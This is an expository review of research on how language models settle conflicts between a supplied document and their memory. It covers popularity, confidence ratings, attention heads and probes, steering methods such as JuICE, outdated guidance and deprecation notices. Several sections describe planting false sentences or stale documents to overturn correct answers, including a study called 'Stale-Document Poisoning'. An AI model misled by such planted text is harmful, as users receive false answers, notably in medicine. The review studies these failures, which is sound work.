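A developer could have the model answer before it reads the brochure, so that it keeps the correct opening year for the Eiffel Tower. But the model would then also keep an old ticket price, or the wrong opening year if its first answer had been 1887, even if the brochure was right. *Three Regimes* can't measure this drawback because all the sentences it tested were false.

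### What popularity can predict

Popularity is measured for a whole subject, so it doesn't distinguish the facts a model knows about that subject from the ones it doesn't. The Eiffel Tower has the same number of page views whether someone asks for its opening year or its ticket price.

Measures of popularity don't always agree either. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views, mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text, and links in a network of facts. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 links but appeared only once in the sampled text.

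A popular subject doesn't guarantee a better answer either. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about a subject. It found that 37% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements were correct for the least popular group of subjects, rising to 48% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's share stayed between 43% and 46%.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) helps to explain why a subject's popularity is a poor test of whether a model's answer is right. It separates errors that draw on a model's real associations with a subject from errors that don't. Answering 1887 for the tower's opening would be an error of association, since construction began that year. For the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were right, 14% were errors of association and 34% were other errors. For the least popular, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%. Popularity therefore helps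 to identify subjects a model knows something about. But among answers that drew on real associations, about four in five were right in both groups, so popularity did little to separate correct memories from mistaken ones.

*Memory vs. Context?* tested more widely whether popularity predicts resistance to a false sentence. It gave 31 open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Seventeen models gave the remembered capital clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Larger models also tended to give remembered answers more often.

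The effect of frequency disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. *Memory vs. Context?* suggests that these models may have trained on so much text that they know even rare countries well, or that general word counts are a poor guide to their training data. A simpler reason may be that the models almost never gave the remembered capital when asked the standard question (0.0% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 2.1% for Qwen3-32B), which left almost no variation for frequency to predict. Both models did know the capitals, since they gave the remembered one about 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead.

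The kind of fact mattered as well. On average, the 31 models kept the remembered answer 58% of the time for official languages but only 7% for company founders and headquarters. Part of that gap exists because some models didn't know the facts to begin with. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name a single book's author even without a false sentence, so they had no correct answer to override when they repeated a false one.

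### Where confidence and correctness come apart

Popularity wouldn't matter much if models resisted documents mainly when they were right, but in *Three Regimes* only Llama 4 Maverick kept its right answers clearly more often than its wrong ones. The paper used the "You said" prompt to compare questions that each model had answered correctly and incorrectly without a document. Llama followed the false sentence 56.6% of the time when its own answer had been right and 83.0% when it had been wrong. Claude's rates were 93.2% and 95.4%, and GPT-5.5's were 98.2% and 98.3%. The paper doesn't give this comparison for the conversation in which Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted more, so the difference may be larger there.

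In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The 200 questions were about either very popular or very obscure subjects, and most models gave high ratings for the popular ones and lower ratings for the obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to page views but weakly correlated with whether the model had known the particular fact. The correlation was 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Across all the questions, confidence followed a subject's popularity more closely than the model's knowledge of the fact for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and followed both about equally for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

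Stated confidence was a better guide to what a model would do. On obscure subjects, the average rating was 4.42 when a model kept the correct answer, 3.70 when it gave neither answer and 2.98 when it followed the false one. But the models gave these ratings after reading the false sentence and writing out their reasoning, so a low rating may be a result of the decision to follow the false answer rather than its cause.

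The paper reports almost no correlation between Claude's confidence and its decisions, and concludes that Claude only appears calibrated. But that figure includes prompts that told models to answer only from the document. Under those prompts, following the document was correct, and a high rating meant confidence in the document. On obscure subjects without those prompts, the correlation was −0.59 for Claude and −0.73 for GPT-4o, so both models followed the false sentence more often when they were less confident. The paper attributes Claude's near-zero correlation to prompts that told it to use its own knowledge, but the −0.59 also includes those prompts.

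An individual confidence rating can still fail to predict whether a model will resist a false statement. When a sentence described Tsutomu Seki as a politician, Claude recalled under two different prompts that he was a Japanese astronomer who had helped discover a comet and taught guitar. It rated its confidence at 4 under both prompts, but accepted the false occupation under one and rejected it under the other.

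A model's confidence can also stay about the same when its accuracy falls sharply. In the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), average confidence was between 54% and 59% whether models chose an obscure name or a popular one, but accuracy was 45% for obscure names and 3% for popular ones. The tests seem to have used popular names as wrong options, which would explain much of the difference in accuracy but not why the models remained just as confident.

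A developer who wants to use confidence should therefore measure it before the document enters the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did, and check it against known answers separately for each kind of question. The developer might then trust the model's answer about an opening year at 80% confidence, but not its answer about a ticket price at 95%.

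## How the model chooses between the two answers internally

A confidence score describes a model's output. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the calculation that produces the output and find which parts make 1899 more likely and which make 1889 more likely.

### The brochure question inside the network

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer contains several *attention heads* and a *feed-forward network*. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the year, a head might bring in "1899" from the brochure and raise that answer's score. A feed-forward network works on one token's list at a time and adds associations learned in training. It might add information pointing to 1889 to the list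 for "Eiffel Tower", and a later head can then bring that information to the end of the prompt.

The roles of the model's components sometimes overlap. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that moves a country's name to the end of the prompt and can also, by itself, convert some countries' names into the names of their capital cities.

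Each component adds its output to the list and leaves the rest in place, so the final scores are roughly sums of contributions. With invented numbers, the sums for the brochure might be:

| | Added to the score of 1899 | Added to the score of 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| Head that copies the year from the brochure | 3.0 | 0 |
| Head that carries facts about the tower | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0 | 0.7 |
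| Everything else | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.8 |

If these are the only two candidates, 1899 has a 67% chance. To test what a component does, researchers change its output and run the model again. They can knock the component out by setting its output to zero, or scale it by multiplying its output by a constant. Knocking out the copying head raises the chance of 1889 to 91%, and halving the head's output raises it to 69%. This arithmetic assumes that the other components stay the same. In a real model, later components work from the altered lists, so their contributions can change too.

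### Early evidence for memory heads and context heads

The first studies of this kind suggested that some attention heads promote what the model remembers and others promote what the text contains. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested Pythia-1.4B with the false statements about capitals that *Memory vs. Context?* later reused. They calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads added to the scores of the city it remembered and the city in the statement, and identified one *memory head* and one *in-context head*.

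Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that matched the false statement from 26% to 86% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. A negative multiplier makes the head lower the remembered city's score, whereas a multiplier of zero would only switch the head off. Strengthening the head had a smaller effect, raising remembered answers only to 50%.

The words this head promoted most strongly were largely geographical, and it did not work as a general switch between memory and text. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to other facts, such as which company made a product, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the text and more invalid ones.

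*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) explains how some of the memory heads work. The prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and GPT-2 small favoured the false name in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the effect against the false name. Both attended to the false name and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false name by five, the true name scored higher in half the cases, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the figure from 30% to 50%. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced the main findings about the heads in both models.

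A head that lowers the score of whatever answer the text supplies could also lower the score of a correct one, such as a new ticket price. A test with only false statements can't detect this problem. The word "Redefine" can also be read as an instruction to accept the new claim, so the true name wasn't clearly the better answer.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, also found that some attention heads in the later layers promote the model's remembered answer while others promote the document's. Their method, PH3, removes heads of one kind so that the model gives the other answer. *Memory vs. Context?* found a similar location in newer models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3. In every model family it tested, the scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

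### A head can change its role

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep these roles when the false text changes. They used six kinds of fact, such as capitals, authors and company founders, at three levels of conflict:

- **No conflict:** the prompt contains only the start of a sentence for the model to complete, such as "The name of the capital city of France is".
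- **Sentence conflict:** one false sentence comes before it.
- **Passage conflict:** a coherent paragraph supports the false answer with invented evidence.

One experiment removed the attention heads, the feed-forward network or both from each of Gemma-2B's 26 layers and measured the probability of the remembered capital. Without false text, almost every removal lowered that probability. With a false sentence the results were mixed, and with a false passage almost every removal raised it. Removing the attention heads raised the probability in all three cases for only six layers, removing the feed-forward network did so for one, and removing both did so for none.

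They then looked at individual heads. These are the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence, with all changes in percentage points:

| Head removed (layer, number) | False answer, sentence | Remembered answer, sentence | False answer, passage | Remembered answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
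| 9, 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

When the supplied text is a single sentence, all four are memory heads by the usual definition, because removing them makes the model more likely to give the text's answer. The paper calls them context heads here, which seems to be a mistake. When the text is a passage, the last two have the opposite effect. Removing head 3 in layer 9 would make Gemma more likely to follow a single sentence but less likely to follow a paragraph.

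It is less clear which feature of the passage reverses the role. A paragraph is longer than a single sentence and puts more text between the false claim and the question. *Memory vs. Context?* found that Li and colleagues' passages made the false answer more likely in all 31 of its models. But adding an unrelated paragraph about plant cells after a single false sentence also raised the share of false answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler lowered that share in several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. The reversal may therefore depend on length and position as well as on the quality of the passage's argument.

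Edits can also partly cancel out when combined. After Gemma read a false passage, removing the one head whose removal helped most raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 12%, and removing the best three raised it to 24%. Removing the best ten raised it to only 14%, although each of the ten removals raised it when made alone.

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified network of two layers, with one head in each. The network has learned to recall facts and to copy whatever followed an earlier use of the same word. If the brochure contains "opened in 1899" and the prompt ends with "opened in", the head in layer 1 marks 1899 as the token that followed "in", and the head in layer 2 uses the mark to copy it. The layer 2 head also stores the link between the tower and 1889, and the network outputs 1899 if

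exp(a) · u > exp(b) · v

Here a and b set how strongly the head attends to the marked year and to the tower's name, u is how strongly it writes a copied token, and v is how strongly it writes a stored fact. With a = 2, u = 1, b = 1 and v = 2, the left side is 7.4 and the right side is 5.4, so the model outputs 1899.

If a researcher classifies both heads as context heads and removes them, the model loses the remembered answer too. If only the layer 1 head were removed, there would be no mark, so the layer 2 head would attend to the tower's name and produce 1889.

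### Running the model twice

The method that Li and colleagues propose, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this by using the outputs that the heads produced before any edit:

1. Scale each head up and down on four sample questions, covering the different levels of conflict. Keep only heads that never make the desired answer less likely, and choose the best few, typically five.
2. Run the model on the real prompt without changes and save the outputs of those heads.
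3. Run it again, and add a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head. A negative scale subtracts it.

In the simplified network, the second run subtracts the copied 1899 that the layer 2 head produced the first time. The head itself stays in place and can still supply 1889. The average percentages of correct answers across the six kinds of fact were:

| Model | Method | No false text | False sentence | False passage |
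|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2B | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2B | JuICE with one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2B | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruction to use memory | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
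| Llama-2-7B | JuICE with one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

With a false passage, the unchanged models almost never gave the right answer, but after the intervention they were about as accurate as with no passage. The models therefore still had the knowledge available internally when they repeated the passage. The heads were selected using only questions about capitals, but they also worked for questions about athletes, books and companies, unlike Yu and colleagues' memory head. The weak results for the instruction are less informative, because all six models were base models, which haven't had post-training and follow instructions poorly.

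JuICE can also push a model towards the supplied text. On NQ-Swap, it raised Llama-2-7B's agreement with the planted names from 24.5% to 49.5%, compared with 29.8% for context-aware decoding. On Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other.

However, the operator has to choose whether JuICE steers the model towards the document or towards its memory. The scores in the table come from steering towards memory when every conflicting text was false, and the same setting would presumably make the model reject a correct text too.

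### Signs of a conflict or a false document

To look for a signal inside the model that might help it choose, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers and predicts something about the prompt or the answer. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained a probe to tell whether a passage contradicted Llama-3-8B's closed-book answer. The probe used the numbers at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers and peaked at about 90% around layer 14. Another probe, which predicted whether the answer would come from the passage or the model's own knowledge, did best from about layer 16, so the conflict becomes detectable slightly before the choice does.

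The main test used NQ-Swap, whose swapped names often leave the text incoherent, so the probe may have partly detected odd text rather than a clash with memory. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, by Tighidet, Mei and colleagues, also found that activity inside several models indicates which source an answer came from. Such a probe doesn't depend on the model's own report of its source.

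*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) traced names through the layers and found that conflicting knowledge remained present throughout, so the answer the model doesn't choose doesn't have to disappear. When the text matched the model's memory, the shared answer gradually built up and had more influence on the output. The paper also reports that separate sets of heads carry the two kinds of knowledge, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Both findings could be right if the sets don't overlap on any one prompt but a head can switch sets between prompts.

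Detecting that a document is false is harder than detecting a conflict. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions, each with a true document, and used a language model to make a false copy of the document by replacing the right answer. They scored each version by how closely the tested model's output matched the parts of the document it attended to most, minus a measure of how much its feed-forward networks changed its predictions. The true version scored higher in 79% of pairs on average across two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

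When Liu and colleagues asked the models for a confidence rating with each version, the true version got the higher rating only about 20% of the time. Ties, such as answering "90" both times, counted as failures, so the rate could fall below chance even if the models didn't prefer false documents.

The 79% comes from comparing two versions of a document, but someone with a single brochure has no corrected copy to compare it with. The four models also answered 44–71% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many pairs the true version also matched the model's memory. The score may therefore measure agreement with memory more than truth, in which case it would fail on the ticket price.

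The same study tested how well a model's internal activity predicts whether its closed-book answer is right. For Llama-2-13B, a classifier based on this activity was correct 78% of the time, compared with 60% for asking the model how confident it was. For Llama-3-8B, asking worked just as well as the classifier, at 79%.

A model can also express less confidence when given a bad document, yet still answer less accurately because of it. Llama-3-8B expressed more confidence with the true document than with an irrelevant one in 94% of pairs, but irrelevant documents still cut its accuracy from 71% to 58%.

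### Putting a signal to use

Reporting a disagreement only requires detecting it, so the probe that Zhao and colleagues built comes closest to being useful for the fourth view. The probe takes almost no extra computation, whereas asking the model to check a document takes another call. But at 90% accuracy on documents with and without a conflict, it would catch 45 of the 50 conflicts in the earlier example of 1,000 documents and raise 95 false alarms.

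To weigh the sources, as the third view requires, the model needs evidence about which one is right. Suppose the 79% signal worked equally well on single documents. A warning that the brochure is false would then be about 3.8 times (0.79/0.21) as likely when the brochure is false as when it is true. If brochures are right in 80% of their conflicts with the model, a warning would lower the odds in the brochure's favour from 4 to 1 to about even. The signal would matter in close cases but would seldom be strong enough to justify rejecting a generally reliable source.

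Both uses treat the answer as coming from either the document or memory. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, object that earlier work places the two at opposite ends of a single scale. They measure them separately because an explanation can draw on both at once. For example, a reply might take the ticket price from the brochure and the opening year from memory, which a single scale can't represent properly.

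Nobody has shown that these signals work in the large, widely used assistants. The heads and probes come mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the tests mostly use short factual questions, though Bae and colleagues look for similar signals in code generation. In a commercial model, only the developer could add such a warning. It is also unclear where to place the probe in a model that reasons before it answers. At the end of the prompt, the next token begins the reasoning, and the model may not settle on 1899 or 1889 until hundreds of tokens later.

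## Whether models accept documents that are newer than their knowledge

A document can contradict a model because the world has changed since the model was trained. In that case, the model's resistance to false documents also makes it reject a correct one.

How much a model should resist depends on the fact's mutability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model learned 99% of facts correctly, that 95% of documents are right, and that one baseball player in five changes team each year. If c is the chance that a fact changes in a year and t is the number of years since training, the chance that the remembered answer is still right is 0.99 × (1 − c)^t. Among conflicts where exactly one source is right, the document's share is then:

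| Fact | Memory still right | Document right, memory wrong | Memory right, document wrong | Conflicts the document wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 99% | 0.95% | 4.95% | 16% |
| Team, one year after training | 79% | 19.8% | 4.0% | 83% |
| Team, two years after training | 63% | 34.8% | 3.2% | 92% |

The model should keep its answer about the birthplace and accept the document's answer about the team, even though both documents are equally reliable.

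### Juan Soto's team and birthplace

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. Its dataset, WikiRecentChanges, contains about 2,350 Wikidata facts that changed during 2025, such as team memberships and political offices, and about as many stable ones, such as birthplaces and native languages. For each fact, Qwen-3-14B generated a plausible false answer and a short paragraph supporting it. It also condensed the subject's Wikipedia page into a true paragraph of similar length.

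One example is the baseball player Juan Soto:

| Question | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Which team does he play for? | New York Mets. The model should accept this, because players change teams. | Chicago White Sox. Mutability gives no reason to reject this. |
| Where was he born? | Santo Domingo. This agrees with the model's memory. | Havana. The model should reject this, because birthplaces don't change. |

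The passages about the Mets and Havana are the useful test because, in those cases, whether a fact can change over time indicates the right answer. The prompt included instructions to judge whether the passage was trustworthy and not to use it just because it was there.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct new answer for 63.7% of the changed facts but also adopted the false answer for 57.8% of the stable ones. Qwen-3-8B accepted false passages about stable facts (87.2%) more often than true passages about changed ones (80.5%).

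These figures include stable facts that the models didn't know. GPT-OSS-120B answered only 57.0% of the stable questions correctly without a passage, and a model that has no idea where Soto was born can't be expected to reject Havana. The detailed results separate the two groups. They give the survival rate for right answers about stable facts and the correction rate for wrong answers about changed ones:

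| Model | Survival rate, stable facts (%) | Correction rate, changed facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.2 | 76.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.7 | 67.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.4 | 79.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 18.4 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.8 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.7 | 83.0 |

If a program accepted passages at random, whatever the question, its rates of defending right answers and accepting true updates would add up to 100%. The sums here range from 93% to 118%, so most of these models did little better than random acceptance. Models that defended more of their right answers generally accepted fewer true updates, although a model that used mutability well could have scored high on both.

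Some of the dataset's categories are debatable. More than a quarter of the stable facts are about someone's political party, religion or citizenship, all of which can change. Nearly a fifth of the changed facts are answers to "Which award did this person receive?", where an older award may also be a right answer. Better categories might raise both rates somewhat, but they would not explain most of Qwen-3-8B's errors, since it accepted a false passage for three quarters of the stable facts it knew.

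### Mentioning change without acting on it

Six of the eight models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wallat and colleagues had Qwen-3-14B check whether the models accepted or rejected the passage in this reasoning based on whether the fact can change over time. They did so in at most 1.3% of cases for stable facts but in 3–36% for changed ones. Wallat and colleagues conclude that models reason differently about the two kinds of fact, but that this seldom affects the answer.

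The dates in the passages may explain part of that difference. The passages about changed facts presented the change as a recent event, usually with a 2025 date, and the check also counted remarks about the model's knowledge cutoff. A model could therefore pass by mentioning that 2025 came after its training, without addressing whether players change teams. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B was asked to name the club of the footballer Adriano Grimaldi. Its reasoning included remarks that 2025 was after its cutoff and that the passage might be hypothetical, but it gave the passage's club because it had no conflicting information.

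A closer look at two of the models divided the reasoning into three steps. The percentages of cases in which each step appeared were:

| Step | Qwen-3-8B, stable fact, false passage | Qwen-3-8B, changed fact, true passage | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact, false passage | GPT-OSS-120B, changed fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a conflict with its own knowledge | 16.8 | 10.2 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
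| Considers whether the fact can change | 16.9 | 29.4 | 79.0 | 90.9 |
| Uses that to accept or reject the passage | 3.1 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 62.9 |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that the smaller model usually fails to detect the conflict, while the larger one detects it but doesn't use its knowledge of whether a fact is likely to change. GPT-OSS-120B's results on stable facts fit this description well. It knew half of the stable facts in this sample and detected a conflict in 42.3% of cases, but it hardly ever used a fact's stability as a reason to reject the passage.

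Size may not be the cause, however, because the comparison has only one model of each size, and the models come from different developers. The figures also seem to come from a prompt that told the models to consider whether facts can change, since GPT-OSS-120B reasoned this way for only 20% of changed facts under the ordinary prompt. If so, the 79.0% may reflect little more than instruction-following.

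### Asking models to consider change

Wallat and colleagues tried two additions to the ordinary prompt. One gave the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff. The other also asked the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time. The percentages of replies that gave the passage's answer were:

| Model | Passage | Ordinary prompt | With dates | With dates and the request |
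|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | True, changed fact | 63.7 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | False, changed fact | 60.6 | 65.5 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | False, stable fact | 57.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | True, changed fact | 80.5 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | False, changed fact | 86.2 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | False, stable fact | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.2 |

With both additions, GPT-OSS-120B used mutability in its reasoning about three times as often, in 60.6% of cases with a changed fact and a true passage. The paper describes the effect on accuracy as small and inconsistent. Accuracy on stable facts barely changed. For changed facts, GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly about 11 points more often when the passage was true, but it also adopted the false answer about 14 points more often when the passage was false.

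Because players change teams, a model that reasons correctly about mutability has as much reason to believe that Soto joined the White Sox as that he joined the Mets, so that second increase isn't a failure of such reasoning. To tell which team he joined, a model needs evidence about the document, such as how often its source is right. The models did fail on the stable facts, where the same reasoning should have made them reject Havana.

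### Knowing which date comes later

To recognise that a document is newer than its knowledge, a model has to know roughly when its knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists models whose stated cutoff differs from the one their developer gives. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave September 2022 instead of April 2024. A model that places its cutoff too early will treat some of its up-to-date knowledge as outdated and may abandon it too easily when a document contradicts it.

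Researchers can also try to infer what year a model treats as the present from its answers about recurring events. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) did this with OLMo 2 models by asking for the latest holders of various titles. The versions fine-tuned on example replies declined to answer 54% of the prompts, so the method gives only partial evidence about those versions.

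In WikiRecentChanges, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about mutability least often when the prompt dated the passage to 2025, although only that label put the passage after the model's June 2024 cutoff and so should have prompted the most thought about change. The model reasoned this way for 20.2% of changed facts with the 2025 label, 35.6% with a 2023 label, and 28.1% with no separate date label. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the models had newer information than a 2023 document and reasoned about change in order to reject it. They report only how often this reasoning appeared, so the labels may have affected the answers differently.

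### When the document is the outdated one

Search systems also return old pages, which can contradict an up-to-date model. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had been reversed. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. The researchers counted an answer as *poisoned* if the model answered correctly without a document but incorrectly after reading the outdated one.

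When the prompt did not tell the models to trust the document, outdated guidance overturned 30% of Llama's right answers and 37% of Qwen's. When the prompt told them to follow it, the rates for four Llama and Qwen models ranged from 17% to 91% across the four fields and were highest in medicine. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 right answers about medicine.

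The same models followed current documents in 97–100% of trials. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that models can use documents but can't tell which ones still apply. The result is weaker evidence that models accept updates, because the test centres on questions that the models already answered correctly. Many of the current documents therefore probably agreed with what the models knew.

A further experiment used 50 reversals with a known date of change. The model saw the same old document and the same question twice, and only the date of the question differed. One date was before the guidance changed and the other after it. The measure was

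gap = share of old answers before the change − share of old answers after it

A model that switches every time has a gap of 1, and a model that ignores the date has a gap of 0. Changing the date alone had only a modest effect. When the prompt also gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less.

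The near-perfect scores show that large models can compare two dates and act on the result. But an old guideline can't contain the date a later one replaced it, so a search system would have to find and add that date. The weak result with dates alone is also partly excusable, because a model that never learned of the change can't tell that the document has expired.

Ahmed and colleagues also confirmed that the date of the question can directly affect the answer. They took the model's internal state where that date appears in the prompt with valid guidance, and copied it into the prompt where the guidance had expired. This shifted the scores towards the old answer by 23.1 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.8 in Llama-3.1-70B. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect. They ran this test on at most 20 cases per model, all of which already showed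 the expected switch.

A search system can help by ranking documents partly by date and by signs that something newer has replaced them. This reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the recorded dates were accurate. This ranking wouldn't help with a brochure the user pasted in.

### Two studies from 2024

Two studies of older models examined parts of the same problem. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, used the number of edits to a Wikidata entry as a measure of mutability. They gave three models with 7 billion parameters short Wikipedia passages, some of them altered to contain a false answer. A model was *persuaded* if it switched to the passage's answer and *stubborn* if it repeated its earlier one instead:

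| Model | Persuaded, static facts (%) | Persuaded, changeable facts (%) | Stubborn, static facts (%) | Stubborn, changeable facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.4 | 61.0 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 | 51.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.5 | 44.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

A document was therefore less likely to update the facts that most need updating. The number of edits also predicted persuasion better than the subject's popularity. Augenstein, whose group ran the study, calls the result counter-intuitive.

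Stubborn answers explain little of this difference, though. They were only 1 to 3 points more common for changeable facts, while persuasion was 17 to 19 points lower, so most of the difference must come from replies that matched neither the passage nor the earlier answer. The models also answered only 7–13% of the questions correctly without a passage, so they seldom had a correct answer to keep. And an edit to Wikidata may correct a mistake instead of recording a change in the world.

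The older finding holds up in the 2026 results from Wallat and colleagues. Among questions that a model got wrong without a passage, a true passage led GPT-OSS-120B to the right answer for 88.3% of stable facts and 60.9% of changed ones. For Qwen-3-8B the figures were 91.8% and 79.9%, and the other six models showed the same pattern. Wallat and colleagues report that models accepted true passages more readily for changed facts, but they define acceptance as the gain over closed-book accuracy. Models had less to gain on stable facts because they already answered more of those questions correctly. The reason for the lower correction rate on changed facts is still unclear. Dates after the cutoff may make a model less likely to accept a passage, and questions about changeable facts often have more than one defensible answer.

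Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested cases where the model was wrong and a real document was right. The models, which included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, kept their wrong answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. On average, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral switched to the right answer in about 77% of cases and to a different wrong answer in about 21%. The questions came from collections older than the models, so most of the errors probably involved facts the models had never learned rather than facts that had changed.

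The 2026 results are similar. When a true passage contradicted a wrong closed-book answer about a changed fact, Qwen-3-8B kept its answer 6.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 14.1%, the highest rate among the eight models. In both years, when models failed to update, they gave some other wrong answer more often than they repeated the old one.

Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appeared in the document. One question was who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model kept its earlier answer, Beyoncé. To test this, they added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text". On questions people had typed into Google, Llama-2-7B then kept 12.5% of its wrong answers, up from 1.4%.

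This matters for updates because an article about a player's move usually also names the old team. That could help explain an odd result in WikiRecentChanges, where six of the eight models adopted false updates more often than true ones. A paragraph based on Soto's Wikipedia page may well mention his earlier teams, which a paragraph invented to put him in Chicago needn't do. Nobody has checked whether this caused the result.

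### Notices about deprecated code

To study outdated knowledge of programming, Bae and colleagues gave coding tasks to Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and recorded which functions and operators the models used in their solutions. They then repeated each task with a notice that one of those functions or operators was *deprecated*, meaning that programmers should stop using it. Some notices also named a replacement function.

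All three models mostly ignored the notices and wrote code from memory. The two larger models followed the notices more often than the smallest one. On the same study's questions about capitals and Olympic winners, however, the larger models relied more on memory. This may be because a sentence about a capital contains the answer, while a deprecation notice requires the model to find another way to write the program, which a small model may be unable to do.

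Code that followed the deprecation notice was correct less often when the notice named a replacement function than when it only declared the old one deprecated. The largest model was also much more likely than the others to use both the old function and its replacement in the same program.

The researchers made up the notices, so these results don't show that models reject real documentation. Models were least likely to follow the notices about operators, and a model is right to reject a claim that Python has abandoned an ordinary operator. A proper test would supply current documentation for a library that really changed after the model's cutoff.

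Ahmed and colleagues also used real changes in software, but they asked models questions instead of having them write programs. Outdated documents overturned 17–35% of the models' correct answers about software, the lowest rates among the four fields tested. This also suggests that documents override models' programming knowledge less easily than their other knowledge. That helps models resist outdated documents, but it could be a drawback when their own knowledge is out of date.

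### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

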